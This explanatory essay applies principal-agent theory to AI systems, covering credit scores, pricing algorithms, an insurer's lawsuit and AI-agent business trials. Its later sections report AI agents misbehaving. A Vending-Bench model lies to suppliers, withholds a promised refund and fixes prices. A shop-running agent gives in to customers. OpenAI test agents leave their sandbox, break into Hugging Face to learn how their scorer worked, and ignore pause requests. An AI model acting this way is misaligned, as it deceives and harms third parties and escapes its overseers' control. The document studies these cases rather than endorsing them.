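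People fill the gaps in their contracts with what they know of law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might lose money, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. A general rule against breaking things would not be enough, because if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, breaking the vase might be the right choice. They therefore think that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms of the people around them, as a human worker does.

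Since they wrote in 2018, developers have trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and these models can often infer what a customer or a manager would consider reasonable. A modern refund system would probably not need a rule against mocking a widow who returns her husband's shoes. This solves much of the problem of knowing the norm. The other problem in the vase example remains, because the system has no wages or reputation to lose if it breaks the norm. The retailer has to rely on the developer's training and on limits it sets itself, such as requiring a manager to approve any refund above 500.

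A principal can also reduce the harm from the gaps by weakening the rewards. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than paying them by test scores if the scores would make them neglect creative problem-solving. By the same reasoning, a retailer that cannot measure how fairly its system treats customers may do better not to score the system on customer retention.

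Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider the opposite approach, which is to widen the reward. A manager who owns the whole company, for example, bears the full cost of his headquarters. Engineers could similarly score the refund system on the retailer's overall results, including profits and press coverage. This would reduce the system's incentive to give money away, but the engineers would have to decide how much to penalize a bad headline, and that formula would have gaps too.

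### Borrowing from the law on delegates

An instruction can also leave open how much the delegate is allowed to do. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which website to use, what to sell or how to find buyers. The common law has dealt with such vagueness for centuries by requiring human delegates to interpret their instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to ask. The retailer would have to limit the questions, because answering too many would defeat the purpose of replacing its clerks.

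The law also requires a delegate to be loyal and to tell the principal what he would want to know. Loyalty is useful because it covers situations that the instructions missed. The duty to disclose is harder to apply, since scientists do not yet have a reliable way to find out what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

A human delegate can normally appoint a helper only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach the principal. AI agents can create other AI agents for part of a task, and Kolt asks whether those helpers should report only to the agent that created them or also to the original principal. A retailer could apply the consent rule as a technical limit on its AI agents. Kolt draws ideas from the law here but does not claim that courts already treat a program as a legal delegate.

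### A longer chain, with a developer in it

In a retailer that employs clerks, shareholders delegate to the board, the board to managers, and managers to the clerks. If an AI agent does the clerks' work, the managers usually depend on a developer as well, which has its own shareholders and plans. The developer may charge for each conversation and so have little reason to keep conversations short. It may also want the retailer's records to train its next model.

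Dowding and Taylor call algorithms in this position "double agents" because they serve both the user and the company that supplies them. Their example is a shopping website that steers customers towards products with a higher mark-up instead of the ones that suit them best. The refund system has to serve the customer, the retailer and the developer, who may all want different things from the same conversation.

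When a retailer uses another company's algorithm, the developer can exploit the retailer's ignorance, as a mechanic can exploit a motorist's, by keeping its methods secret or relying on the retailer's lack of expertise. But the developer does not fully understand its own model either, and the resulting errors can hurt both companies. When the system wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer may not be able to tell whether the refusal was a commercial choice or an accident, and managers may sometimes find that confusion convenient.

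Korinek and Balwit note that the usual contrast between people and machines is less sharp than it looks. Economists assume that an employer must work around an employee's existing goals, while engineers can give a machine new ones. But parents and military leaders try to change people's goals, and programmers often have to work around software they cannot rewrite. A retailer that rents an AI agent is in much the same position as an employer. The retailer can give instructions, set limits and check results, but only the developer can retrain the model.

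The developer cares about money, so the older tools still work on it. The retailer can pay it by results, demand compensation for errors or take its business elsewhere. Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. Dowding and Taylor want competition among suppliers for a similar reason, along with independent reviewers who compare their products. These remedies are weaker if every supplier builds on the same underlying model, because changing suppliers may not remove the faults.

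### Does an algorithm have interests of its own?

Dowding and Taylor assume that today's algorithms pursue objectives but cannot form, or deliberately hide, preferences independent of their design. If so, the retailer does not have to worry that its refund system will steal the money, as a clerk might.

An algorithm can learn to pursue a goal that nobody intended. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic", because their pursuit of a score can leave their designers worse off even if the systems don't try to outwit them. They reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that would act to resist changes to their rewards or avoid being shut down.

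Language models can acquire unwanted tendencies in a similar way. Developers often train them on people's ratings of their replies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training will make agreement more common, even if the developer wanted accuracy. Kolt cites research on such flattery, and on models that withhold information strategically. A refund system that tends to agree with customers might approve a refund for anyone who insisted, even though neither the retailer nor the developer wanted that.

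Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest. But the principal-agent problem can arise without self-interest, because it requires only a lasting difference between what the principal wants and what the delegate does that the principal cannot easily see. For example, the retailer loses money when its refund system gives in, even though the system gains nothing.

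If the garages switched from brake pads to wiper blades, that would suggest they had a goal and not merely a habit. The retailer can look for a similar switch in its system by forbidding cash refunds to customers who insist on them without evidence. If the system stops giving in to those customers, the retailer has probably fixed a narrow fault. If it starts offering them vouchers and free delivery instead, the tendency extends beyond cash refunds. The garages' owners might need years to find this out, but the retailer could run the test overnight on a copy of the system.

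## Can managers use an opaque algorithm to hide their own choices?

The retailer could run a test overnight to find out what its refund system was doing, but only if someone there wanted to know. The managers who would have to order the test are often the ones who chose the system, and they may benefit from it.

### A rule obeyed at the owners' expense

Suppose a bank earns 100 on each loan a borrower repays and loses 900 on each default. The bank breaks even on borrowers with a 10 per cent risk of default, because nine repayments bring in 900 and one default loses 900. The owners therefore tell their lending manager to refuse anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent. They also pay him 5 for every loan he makes.

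The manager chooses the credit score that the bank will use, and he picks one that puts every borrower's risk a third too low. The bank then lends to people its owners meant to refuse:

| True risk | Risk on the score | Decision | Owners' average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6% | Lend | Gain 10 |
| 12% | 8% | Lend | Lose 20 |
| 15% | 10% | Lend | Lose 50 |
| 18% | 12% | Refuse | None |

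If 200 borrowers have true default risks between 10 and 15 per cent, with a mean of 12.5, then on average 175 repay, bringing in 17,500, and 25 default, costing 22,500. The manager has followed the written rule on every loan, yet the owners lose 5,000 on the loans and owe him another 1,000 for making them.

A manager who uses a credit-scoring algorithm can get risky borrowers approved without giving the order to loan officers, who might object. He can choose the most generous of several scoring products, or ask engineers to train a model on records from boom years, when few people defaulted. If the owners complain, he can say that he trusted the experts. That may be true, since an honest manager could have chosen the same algorithm by mistake.

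### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

The example assumes that someone who would never falsify a borrower's file might still choose a score that has the same effect. There is some experimental support for this. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die, and paid them one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. Participants could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to leave the reporting to a simple program. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half of those offered a program did so. The results were nearly the same in both:

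| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with a rule, a participant had to tell the program to report, for example, a three as a six, while with the dial she only had to ask for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid stating, even to themselves, what they are asking for.

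The last figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The stakes were also 60 cents at most, whereas a bank manager has a large bonus to gain and a career to lose. The order of the results is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

A supplementary experiment put participants in a position closer to the manager's by letting them choose a delegate after seeing how each one had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest delegates and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

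The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a person and for a language model. In about a quarter of these instructions, participants asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more from machines than from people. In a similar game about tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants on average wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent.

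Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Developers have since replaced the four models in the study, so current systems may refuse more often or less. The most effective remedy was to end the user's own instructions with a sentence forbidding the model to misreport. A manager who wanted the misreporting would be unlikely to add that sentence, so someone else would have to control that part of the system.

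### What an audit can find

The bank's owners could wait to see how many loans default. The score implied that about 17 of the 200 borrowers would default, and 25 did. Chance alone would seldom produce such a gap, but a mild recession could, so the manager could blame the economy. The owners could also pay him 5 for each repaid loan and charge him 45 for each default. He would then lose money on average, as they do, on any borrower whose risk of default was above 10 per cent. But he would have to wait years to know what he had earned, and he might refuse good borrowers for fear of a recession.

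In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study how to check a scoring formula before anyone uses it. In their model, a principal lets a delegate choose a formula that predicts something, such as who will repay a loan. The principal might be a regulator overseeing a lender, or a company overseeing the manager who screens its job applicants. The delegate knows the whole formula, but the principal sees only a summary of how its predictions vary with a few factors, because the formula is too complicated or its maker keeps it secret. In the version they solve in detail, both sides know the same facts about the borrowers, so any advantage the delegate has comes from the complexity of the formula.

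The principal decides what a summary of the formula must look like, and the delegate picks the formula he likes best among those that fit. He therefore follows her wishes on everything the summary covers and his own on the rest. Suppose a manager scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their employment. If the company checks only how much a degree counts, he can decide how much the gaps count. If more women than men have gaps, the score may still put women at a disadvantage.

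The principal could avoid this by insisting on a formula simple enough to read in full. She would then have complete control, but she would lose whatever accuracy the extra detail provided. Blattner and colleagues prove that a complex formula with an audit serves her better when:

*the error left after a few factors explain the disagreement < the error left after a few factors explain the formula she wants*

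A simple formula is worth insisting on only if the formula the delegate would choose differs widely from the one the principal wants, in ways that are hard to summarise, or if a few factors already predict the outcome well.

In the bank, the owners want the true risk and the manager wants two-thirds of it, so they disagree by a third of the true risk. Blattner and colleagues measure error by squaring it. If the audit and the simple score use the same factors, the audited complex score therefore has only a ninth of the simple score's error. On these assumptions the owners should keep the complex score and audit it. (This treats the manager as wanting a score that is exactly a third too low. If he cared only about the number of loans, he would want it lower still.)

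A simple formula can even create a conflict between the developer and the buyer. For example, a developer might build a test for heart disease using patients who are younger than those at the hospital that buys it. A flexible formula can be accurate for both young and old patients, which serves both the developer and the hospital. With a simpler formula, the developer has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, and will choose the balance that suits its own sample.

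It also matters which factors an explanation covers. A score that understates everyone's risk by a third is fairly easy to catch, because any good summary of it will look wrong. But suppose the score is accurate for most people and understates by half the risk of those who have recently borrowed against their homes. A general explanation describes the factors that matter most to the score overall, such as missed payments, and these may look normal. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best audit uses the factors that best predict where the two sides disagree. The owners therefore need to ask what the manager stands to gain before asking how the score works. Since they pay him by the loan, they should look at the borrowers who only just qualify and at whatever brought their scores below the cutoff.

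To try this out, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit files belonging to people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built a score from 518 variables to predict who would default within two years, and imagined a lender that approved anyone with at least an 85 per cent chance of repaying. Their imaginary regulator wanted to narrow the gap between minority and other borrowers, and could check only five variables:

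| Score | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, as the regulator would want it | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, with a targeted audit | Below 0.1 | 0.103 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap, and the score was still more accurate than the simple one. The audit examined variables closely related to group membership, such as a person's average credit limit, while the general explanation focused on past trouble with debt.

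Their second test is more like the bank's problem, because its regulator worries more than the lender does about losses in a recession. Targeting the audit made little difference there, because the factors that revealed the disagreement were also good general predictors of default. The prediction error in a recession was 0.156 with either kind of audit and 0.178 with no audit.

These are simulations on real credit records, and some of the inputs are guesses. The researchers inferred who belonged to a minority from names and addresses, and they assumed that all of a group of recently rejected applicants would default in a recession. In their model, the delegate also doesn't respond to an audit by distorting the rest of the formula more, though a real manager who learned which five variables the auditors were checking might do so.

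### The case for secrecy

The manager may reply, perhaps with good reason, that letting anyone examine the score would be dangerous. Suppose the score rewards people for having savings on the day they apply. If the bank publishes this, risky applicants will borrow money from a relative for a day. The score will then predict repayment less well, and the bank will have to charge everyone more. For the same reason, tax authorities don't disclose what triggers an inspection. Rival lenders could also copy a score that took the bank years to develop, which would give other banks less reason to invest in a better one. Because an honest bank would want secrecy for both reasons, they give a dishonest manager good cover.

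Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both dangers can be real but expect companies to exaggerate them. They are mainly concerned with the public, and they treat a company that decides who gets credit, work or housing as the public's delegate. This stretches the usual idea of a delegate, since the public did not hire the company. They use it because the law gives such companies public duties, including a duty not to discriminate, and outsiders cannot see how well the companies carry them out. A bank's manager similarly owes duties to the bank's owners, who have much the same difficulty seeing how well the manager carries them out.

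According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure leads to serious gaming only when four conditions all hold. The system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure. The disclosure must concern something people can change. Changing it must be worth the effort and expense, and it must make them look more deserving without making them so. Someone who pays off her debts to raise her credit score is not gaming the system, because she has become a better borrower. Applicants cannot change their age. They also have no influence over the data that engineers used to train the system, so the bank could describe that data without enabling gaming.

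They argue that a trade secret should last only as long as a company needs it to recover its investment. Competitors can usually buy a product, take it apart and work out how to make it, which limits how long the secret is worth having. They cannot do this with a credit score, because each borrower sees only her own result, even if the law entitles her to an explanation. The bank may also have collected the data cheaply through its ordinary business. The secret could therefore last much longer than the bank's costs justify.

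Cofone and Strandburg propose that a company start by disclosing its error rates, which they think it can do without helping cheats or competitors. They count both undeserved favourable decisions and undeserved unfavourable ones. If both are rare in every social group, there is little reason to suspect the designers, and concerns about gaming and trade secrets can determine how much else to disclose. If both are common, the company has to justify using such a poor system. It might be able to if, for instance, it needs only a rough first sift and a better system would cost more than the mistakes do.

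Most systems probably fall somewhere in between. For these, Cofone and Strandburg would look for mistakes that mostly go one way or mostly affect one group. A system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall could be wrong for 3 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another. Strong patterns like this would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to explain them or reveal more. It could reveal the details in stages, or only to an official inspector. This would remove much of the reason for secrecy, because borrowers and competitors would not see the details.

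An auditor has to weigh mistakes by the harm they do. If the bank had refused all 200 borrowers, as its owners wanted, it would have made 175 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid. With the manager's score, it makes only 25 mistakes, all of them bad loans. Yet using the score costs the owners 5,000, because a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns. Cofone and Strandburg warn about a similar trick, in which designers reduce the total number of errors and neglect the most harmful ones.

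A company's mistakes are also hard to count. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or using the records engineers used to test the system. Either could work, as long as the manager does not choose the sample.

### The nH Predict dispute

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, involves a similar suspicion about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020, developed the program. The patients were members of Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide government-funded cover, mainly to people over 65.

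In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's estimate. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions but helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. It says coverage depends on the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

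The company's account of the program and the reporters' account of the target could both be true. An estimate that someone will need 20 days of care doesn't by itself end payment on the twentieth day, but it comes close to doing so if employees have to keep to it. If the target applied to each patient, it left a margin of less than five hours on a 20-day stay. If it applied to an employee's whole caseload, she could allow one patient a longer stay but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others.

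The bank's manager needed a score that was wrong, but NH Predict's estimates could be right on average and still lead an insurer to cut off care too early, because many patients take longer than average to recover. The managers' choice would then be how much freedom to give staff to depart from the estimate, and an auditor who examined only the program would miss it.

The families of two members who had died brought the case in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrides several of their state-law claims but, according to Midpage's summary in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), let them continue with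 claims that the company broke the terms of its own coverage documents. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that UnitedHealth broke its promises to members, which is different from showing that the program was inaccurate.

The plaintiffs have had some success in obtaining UnitedHealth's records. The court refused the company's request to narrow the search for evidence. Then, on 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the order covers how the algorithm works, who developed it, what they wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. Much of this concerns people's intentions, which nobody could learn from the formula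 alone. The order did not decide whether the allegations are true.

The case is still some way from a verdict. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in August that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. According to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other members.

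### The person nearest the machine

When a patient goes home too early, an insurer that leaves the final decision to its staff can say that a person made it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an employee in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its designers.

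One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on their control panel had led them to think that an open valve was closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the arrangement that put them in that position.

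The bank's manager hopes that people will blame the algorithm. In a moral crumple zone, they blame a person who works with it. The manager could benefit from both. Suppose he has a loan officer confirm 300 of the score's decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. When a borrower defaults, her name is on the approval instead of his. An accountability sink would leave the owners with nobody to question, but here they can question the loan officer, and that may satisfy them.

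She shares the responsibility if she had good reason to refuse the loan and could have done so without penalty. Someone in her position can be a valuable safeguard, since most people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments refused to cheat when their instructions plainly asked for it. But she has no way of knowing that she is being asked to cheat, because her screen shows a 10 per cent risk, which the rule allows, when the true figure is 15.

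## What have companies' algorithms done that nobody ordered?

The bank's manager wanted more loans than its owners did, and he picked a score that would lead to more. Other algorithms have done things that nobody at their companies seems to have asked for. The evidence comes mainly from pricing software, trials in which AI agents run small businesses, and two intrusions by OpenAI's AI agents in 2026. In each case, the conduct might have come from the owners' wish for profit, the managers' instructions, or something the system learned in training.

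### Prices that rise without an agreement

Suppose two car parks stand on the same street. They have almost no daily costs, and the number of cars each attracts depends on both prices:

*cars per day = 120 − 10 × own price + 5 × rival's price*

If each owner picks the most profitable price given what the other charges, both end up charging 8 and each earns 640 a day. If both charged 12, each would earn 720. Competition law generally forbids them to agree on this, and each would be tempted to break the agreement anyway, because an owner who dropped to 9 while the other stayed at 12 would earn 810.

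Economists have long known that rivals can keep prices high without an agreement if each punishes the other's cuts. Say the second car park responds to a cut by dropping its own price the next day, and both then raise their prices gradually:

| Day | First car park's price | Second car park's price | First car park's profit | Compared with 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 810 | +90 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 640 | −80 |
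| 3 | 9 | 9 | 675 | −45 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 700 | −20 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 715 | −5 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 720 | 0 |

The first car park gains 90 on the first day and loses 150 over the next four, so it does better to leave its price alone.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to behave like this. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how profitable each price will be in each situation, defined here as the pair of prices from the previous round. The program mostly tries prices at random at first, and later mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. The programs had access to each other's prices but no other way to communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

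The pairs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and earned roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. For the car parks, that would be between 696 and 712 a day. Calvano and his colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the old price. In most cases the forced cut lost money.

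The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, so a company would have to train such a program in a simulation first. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs can learn much faster. In some runs, they reached high prices at which neither program could have done better by changing its strategy.

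### Punishment or ignorance?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) accept that the programs reach high prices but dispute the explanation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they repeated Calvano's simulation and saw the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off learning, tested the finished strategies, and concluded that the retaliation deters only a cut that no profit-seeker would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, and prices stayed high because the programs never tried them.

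Programs can also arrive at high prices through a statistical mistake. Suppose each car park's program estimates how its own price affects its number of customers but ignores its rival's price. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each car park loses only 5 cars when its price goes up by 1. It would lose 10 if its rival's price stayed the same, but the rival's increase sends 5 back. The program therefore underestimates how much drivers care about price and calculates that the best price is 12. The car park would earn more at 9, but the program cannot detect this unless it changes its price while its rival's stays the same.

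*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that similar simple pricing systems can keep prices above the competitive level without learning to make threats, even if the companies' programs are not exactly synchronized.

The high prices may also be fragile. They can fall to competitive levels when programs face opponents they did not train with, according to the review in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025). Most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes, and both theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

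Under both explanations, the owners wanted profit, and their programs found a way to get it that nobody had specified. A program that punishes price cuts has something like a policy of defending the high price, while one that misjudges its customers has no such policy and makes its owners money through a lucky mistake.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three other economists. Pricing software became widely available in about 2017. There was no public list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how stations set prices, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

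Where two stations competed, their margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. In an early version of the study, the rise was 28 per cent and took about a year to appear. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. If the software had raised margins merely by judging demand better, those stations should have gained too. The delay also suggests gradual learning more than a decision by managers to charge more from the start.

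But the researchers could see only prices, and managers might have contributed through the settings they chose. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that prices can rise for everyone just because one seller has faster software than its rivals. A slow seller gains little from a price cut that a fast one will match within minutes. Managers decide how fast their software responds, even if they never think of this as a way to raise prices.

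The owners could see the higher margins in their accounts and had no obvious reason to complain. An outside auditor could easily miss the problem. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses simulations in which the auditor doesn't know the sellers' true costs. An excessive price can then pass for a competitive price charged by a seller with high costs.

A manager can also ask a language model to set prices without training it on the market. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 in a market much like Calvano's and told it to maximise long-run profit. Pairs of models soon charged more than the competitive price. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Neither version of the instructions mentioned cooperation. A manager could therefore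 unknowingly raise her customers' prices by rewording a sentence. She could also do it on purpose, much as participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiment turned a dial towards profit.

### RealPage and shared data

The complaint against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to American landlords, was mostly about human choices, although people often cite the company as an example of algorithmic collusion. The US Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them, and that RealPage pressed them to accept its recommendations. The complaint quoted a landlord who called this use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing".

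RealPage maintained that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. But if the allegations were true, the landlords knew they were pooling their data and the software worked as its makers had designed it to, so the collusion did not require a program that had learned to collude.

In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, train its models only on data at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty under the agreement.

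### AI agents in charge of a shop

Pricing software makes one kind of decision, but a Claude model made many kinds when it ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

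The shop lost money. Employees talked the AI agent into giving them discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspected it had trained the model to be so helpful that the model gave in to customers too easily. If so, the losses came from training rather than from the shop's goal or instructions.

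In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools largely ended the losses. Anthropic also added an AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but the agent approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

A simulation of the business brought out the opposite fault. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an AI agent runs an imaginary vending machine and negotiates with simulated suppliers. In the second edition, it starts with $500 and has to do whatever it takes to have as much money as possible after a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The model promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't send it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several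 competing machines, it proposed common prices to its rivals, and they agreed.

The instruction explains some of this. It didn't explicitly forbid price fixing, though a human manager told to do "whatever it takes" would probably assume that price fixing was still forbidden. There were also signs that the model had identified its situation as a simulation, which may have made it more likely to cheat customers, and no supplier could sue it. The simulation shows what a model will do under a one-sided instruction when nobody can get hurt, but not how often the same model would cheat real customers or whether a company's ordinary rules and approvals would stop it.

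AI agents can behave less ethically when they work in teams than when they work alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on consultancy and software tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. On average, the teams did significantly better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one, even though developers had trained the individual models to behave ethically.

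In the consultancy tasks, a single AI agent was more likely than a team to refuse a client's request. In a team, one agent drafted a proposal, others improved it from the point of view of their specialities, and the agent that combined their work was less likely to refuse. Refusals were only part of the explanation, since when single agents did the job, their work was also less harmful. In the software tasks, the conflict between the goals usually became clear only as the work went on, so an agent doing one part of the job could easily miss it.

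This resembles the manufacturer whose three managers each sign off one part of a purchase that all of them oppose. But the teams pursued the business goal they had been given rather than inventing a new one, and no member had the job of judging the result as a whole. The tasks also had an ethical conflict built in, so the results do not show how often such conflicts would arise in ordinary office work.

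### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were meant to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

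AI agents found a way onto the internet, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data. During the break-in, they discussed their tasks with one another on a message board they had improvised on an internal OpenAI service. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

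*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The AI agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, but agrees that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how they had found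 the answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack another company, but OpenAI had trained them to score well. Its researchers went back through the records of a training run that contributed to the main model. They found that attempts to get around the limits of a task had become more common during the run, and that training had reinforced these attempts. The garages' sales target could have spread overselling in much the same way.

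### Was the swarm a group agent?

The AI agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and in some ways they behaved like an organisation. They divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether and looked for access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

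The swarm partly met List's conditions for a group agent, since it gathered information, had a common aim and acted on it. But it was not very unified. Its members got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, although more than 90 per cent of the 533 active at its height quickly joined in. Activity against Hugging Face dropped once many of the AI agents, including all the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, but the attack had also produced little that would help them trick the scorer, so it is hard to know whether the swarm could have survived losing its leaders.

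The habit of collaborating outlasted any one group. In early July, OpenAI's repairs wiped out the first message board, and by 8 July other AI agents had built a new one by a different method. This looks like the garages' switch from brake pads to wiper blades. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the model behind these agents had been in training while the first board existed. The tendency to collaborate may therefore have been in the model rather than in the swarm.

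### Who at OpenAI knew

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the break-in. The technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an AI agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Security staff traced an alert to the test and found that AI agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
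| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken control of the internal service | They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert led staff to evidence of a link with Hugging Face | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

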